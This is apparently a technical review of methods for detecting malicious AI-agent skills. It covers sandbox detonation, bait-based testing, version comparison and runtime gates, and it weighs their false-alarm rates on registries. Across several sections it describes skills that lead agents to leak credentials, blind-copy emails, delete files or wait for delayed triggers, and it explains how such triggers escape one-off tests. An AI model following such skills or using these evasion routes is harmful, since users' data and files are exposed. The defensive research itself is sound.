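In most of the misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no harmful behavior to observe. That caution protects users, but it makes the agent less useful for testing skills. Other attacks failed because they needed a live server, an access key or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit.

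### A pipeline that reads and runs

Truong-Le and colleagues run each skill once in a sandbox for up to five minutes, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. They tell the agent to take only safe, local steps and to skip anything that would use real credentials, send data out or run an unknown program. The agent notes what it skipped and why. These rules protect the testers, but they mean that much of the evidence concerns a skill's instructions rather than its effects. *AgentSpy* (2026) instead lets the attack run to its end in isolation, so that every step that breaks a rule raises an alert.

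The pipeline gives each suspicious pattern in the run a starting score of 40, 70 or 100, depending on its severity, and multiplies it by a weight for the quality of the evidence. The weight is 0.45 for a remark by the agent with nothing behind it, 0.70 for a dangerous instruction that appears in the skill's files, 1 for observed behaviour and 1.15 for behaviour that several records confirm. If e₁ is the highest result, the runtime score is

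S = min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × the sum of the other results + bonus),

where the bonus, at most 15, rewards independent evidence. For example, a medium-severity instruction that the agent skipped counts 70 × 0.70 = 49, and a low-severity action that it carried out counts 40. Together they score 49 + 4 = 53 before any bonus, well above the threshold of 35. The strongest evidence dominates, so an attacker can't dilute it with harmless activity. The researchers have not tested how much their results depend on these weights.

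A group of language-model agents then weighs the runtime record, the static findings and the skill's own text, and gives a verdict. To measure what each kind of evidence contributes, Truong-Le and colleagues withheld some of it and repeated the test on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. They report F1, a score that combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

It reaches 1 only if a detector catches every malicious skill without a false alarm.

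| Evidence given to the judging models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's text only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Text and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Text and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Text, static findings and runtime evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Runtime evidence made the largest difference. Static findings alone led the models to flag so few skills that they missed 52 attacks, but the same findings helped when combined with a runtime record. This added benefit is less certain because it amounts to only five skills. If static findings had no effect and each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about one time in 16.

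On the same 140 skills, Cisco's default scanner caught 73 of the malicious ones, a recall of 0.91, but also flagged 33 benign ones. With its optional language model, it caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 benign ones. The full pipeline also caught 68, a recall of 0.85, but flagged only five benign skills.

This comparison somewhat favours the pipeline, because its main judging model has 122 billion parameters and the one in Cisco's scanner had 8 billion. The results also depend on the rule for turning findings into a verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if the default scanner raised any alert. Yang and colleagues required a finding of high severity or worse, and under that rule the scanner without a language model caught 36 per cent of malicious skills and flagged 12 per cent of benign ones.

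Yang and colleagues also show that reading skills can work much better than the 0.70 in the first row. They tested skill-vetter, a checklist that guides a coding agent through a skill's files without running them. With a mid-sized open model, it caught 93 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of benign ones. The test sets differ, so this result does not show that skill-vetter is better than the pipeline. But it suggests that part of the pipeline's gain from running skills was due to a weak reading-only baseline.

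One of the pipeline's false alarms was research-lookup, a benign skill that installs a vendor's program and uses an access key. The run found nothing wrong, and the runtime score was 27.5, below the threshold. The models that interpreted the run overrode this result, and the final score was 92. The pipeline's report described the installation as a harmless setup step, then listed the same command as an attack.

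### What an alarm is worth on a registry

More than half of the skills in the pipeline's test were malicious. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the confirmed share was 0.16 per cent. If p is the share of malicious skills, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The table applies this to a registry of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Precision |
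|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's default scanner | 146 | About 54,900 | 0.3% |
| Full pipeline | 136 | About 8,300 | 1.6% |
| SkillDetonate | 155 | About 2,000 | 7% |

Even SkillDetonate would raise about 13 false alarms for each correct one. For half its alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.15 per cent. Showing that convincingly would require testing about 2,000 benign skills without a false alarm.

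The calculation assumes that each detector would do as well on a registry as in its test, which is doubtful. Planted attacks differ from real ones, and registry skills are more varied than a few dozen benign samples. SkillDetonate's false-alarm rate of 2 per cent comes from three errors on 150 benign files, which were three versions each of 50 skills. Even if all 150 were independent, the true rate could be from 0.4 to 5.7 per cent, which would put the precision from about 27 down to 3 per cent.

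SkillDetonate's false-positive rate also depends on who writes the list of trusted addresses. Yang and colleagues describe a legitimate skill, clawcall, that a scanner blocked for sending its access key back to the service that issued it. SkillDetonate would probably flag such a skill too unless the service was on the list. To avoid such false positives, a registry would have to list every service a skill's author might use.

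The share of malicious skills is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills that the survey had labelled malicious and upheld only 95 of the labels, which would lower SkillDetonate's precision to between 4 and 5 per cent. If 7.7 per cent of skills were malicious, as Koi's counts imply for ClawHub in February, its precision would be about 80 per cent. The detector could therefore be very useful on some registries but a nuisance on others.

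The alarm rate on ClawHub is already high. Yang and colleagues collected its audit reports and found that SkillSpector warns against installing 45.8 per cent of about 84,600 skills. Even at Koi's rate of malicious skills, at most one in six of those warnings could concern a malicious skill.

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* calls SkillDetonate's false-positive rate low enough for a check that runs once at installation. That is fair for an individual, who would have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one false alarm after installing 20 harmless skills. A registry would do better to use the alarms to decide which skills a person reads first.

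### Sleepers in the sandbox

SkillDetonate defines its target malware as self-contained, meaning the skill's own files produce the harm when an agent follows them. AIR's brand-landingpage skill falls outside that definition. Before AIR replaced the linked page, the integrity rule might have flagged the skill for installing Stitch, but it would have flagged a harmless skill for the same reason. The 97 and 87 per cent figures therefore don't measure how well SkillDetonate handles later changes to outside content.

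The researchers propose running SkillDetonate once per skill, but each later version needs a new run. A check on July 5 would have passed the Paperclip look-alikes. A run after July 11 could have caught them, but only if the agent had opened the setup file, which it might not have done when asked to plan some work.

One clean run in either system cannot rule out a trigger that hasn't fired. The pipeline has an advantage because it also reads the skill's files, but Truong-Le and colleagues warn that an attack may need a particular request, a service missing from the test, or more time. Neither group reports separate results for delayed attacks.

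Both systems could detect part of an attack that uses stored memory. They record changes to files, so they could detect a skill writing to the agent's notes during the test. But neither opens a second session to see what the agent does with those notes.

Repeated runs should catch more triggers, but SkillDetonate's researchers have not measured how many more. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once and say they did not test whether a second run would give the same verdict.

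SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. A registry with 500 new skills a day could use SkillDetonate to test them one after another in about 21 hours. But daily retests of the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub would require about 150 sandboxes running around the clock.

### Building the conditions for an attack

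Varying the test conditions, unlike simply repeating a test, has some experimental support. In *Runtime Skill Audit*, Lan and Xiao (2026) describe a skill that tidies files but also sends certain data files away for "review". In an empty folder it does nothing wrong. Their system works out which files, memories or services a skill might misuse, puts imitations of them in the sandbox and writes a plausible request that should lead the agent to them. It caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and flagged 4 of 50 benign ones.

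*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes this further. It first checks the skill for behaviour that goes beyond the advertised task, then creates only the conditions that behaviour needs, much as MineSweeper set the clock for a worm. Each test runs the same task four times, once for each combination of with or without the skill and with or without the added bait. If the agent also deletes a file in the runs without the skill, the skill did not cause the deletion.

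According to its files, oura-briefing, one skill in the test, asks the user before deleting temporary files. A reviewer program that read the files treated this as true. When SkillSentry put bait files in the folder and ran the task without giving permission, the skill deleted them.

SkillSentry caught 96 per cent of malicious skills on one benchmark and 95 per cent on another, with false-positive rates of 4 and 2 per cent. When the researchers removed the reading stage and only ran the skills, it caught between 2 and 8 per cent, because ordinary tasks seldom met the hidden conditions. Judging by the percentages, this comparison probably used only a few dozen skills, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. SkillDetonate could do well without a reading stage because most of the attacks it faced were meant to happen at the first opportunity.

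The preparation takes a lot of computation. SkillSentry used about 188,000 input tokens and took two minutes per skill in a test of its overhead. SkillSentry can also prepare only for conditions it finds in the skill's files. If a skill waits for a reply from its author's server, the tester can imitate the server but has to guess the reply. Lan and Xiao likewise warn that a skill that passes may still cause harm in response to a request or outside event that nobody tried.

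Both SkillSentry and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) have a separate verdict for tests that never reached the suspicious part of a skill. This is better than calling the skill clean. A registry could show "not fully tested" on the listing and test the skill again under other conditions.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

When an author updates a skill, the new version can be compared with the old one. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested a check that treats each update as a new submission. It verifies the publisher, restricts which software libraries the skill may use and measures how much the meaning of the instructions has changed. The check caught 92.5 per cent of malicious updates, but it also stopped 37 per cent of benign ones, often because an honest author had reorganised the text. At that rate, a team that received ten harmless updates a week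 would have to review about four.

The size of a change is a weak test of its danger. Some malicious instructions in the experiment stayed under the size limit, and the harmful change to postmark-mcp was one line.

Comparing behaviour would make more sense. A tester could give the old and new versions the same tasks and bait, then check whether the new one contacts new network addresses, reads new files or adds new recipients. SkillSentry's paired runs could do this with little change if a run of the old version replaced the run without a skill. An honest rewrite should show almost no such differences, while postmark-mcp 1.0.16 would have added a recipient to every email. Neither Badhe and Tiwari nor SkillSentry's researchers report such a test, and it would still miss a new payload whose trigger didn't fire during the test.

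### Watching a skill in use

All these tests run before the user relies on the skill. Monitoring during use checks the agent's actions as they happen, so it can respond to a page that changed that morning or a trigger that fired for the first time. It also has to stop a harmful action rather than just record it, because the data is real.

*SkillGuard* (2026) checks a skill's permissions each time the agent calls a tool. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) places a gate on everything the agent sends out and compares the recipient, object and amount with what the user approved. Such a gate should have stopped postmark-mcp's blind copies if it could read the outgoing request. Gao and colleagues report that their gate let no malicious skill through and blocked no benign one. Perfect scores in a first test are weak evidence of how the gate would perform in daily use, and the test covered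 only what left through the network, not skills that destroy files.

Badhe and Tiwari had more mixed results with a monitor that labels sensitive data and checks every tool call. It cut the success rate of the attacks in their test from 100 to 23 per cent. The labels depended on exact text, so they disappeared when the model summarised a private document in its own words. SkillDetonate avoids this problem by never showing the model the real secret. That works in a test, but in real use an agent has to read a user's email to summarise it.

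Monitoring also creates a privacy risk that sandbox tests with imitation data do not. The SkillGuard paper suggests that its checks could also record which data each skill accessed. After an incident, this record would show which credentials to replace. But it would also list the user's private files and correspondents, and would itself be worth stealing. If the monitor relies on a language model run by another company, that company may receive the content too. It would be safer to keep the record on the user's own machine, store addresses and file names without the contents, and delete old entries. But a monitor that deletes its records after a week could not help trace an instruction a skill saved a month earlier.
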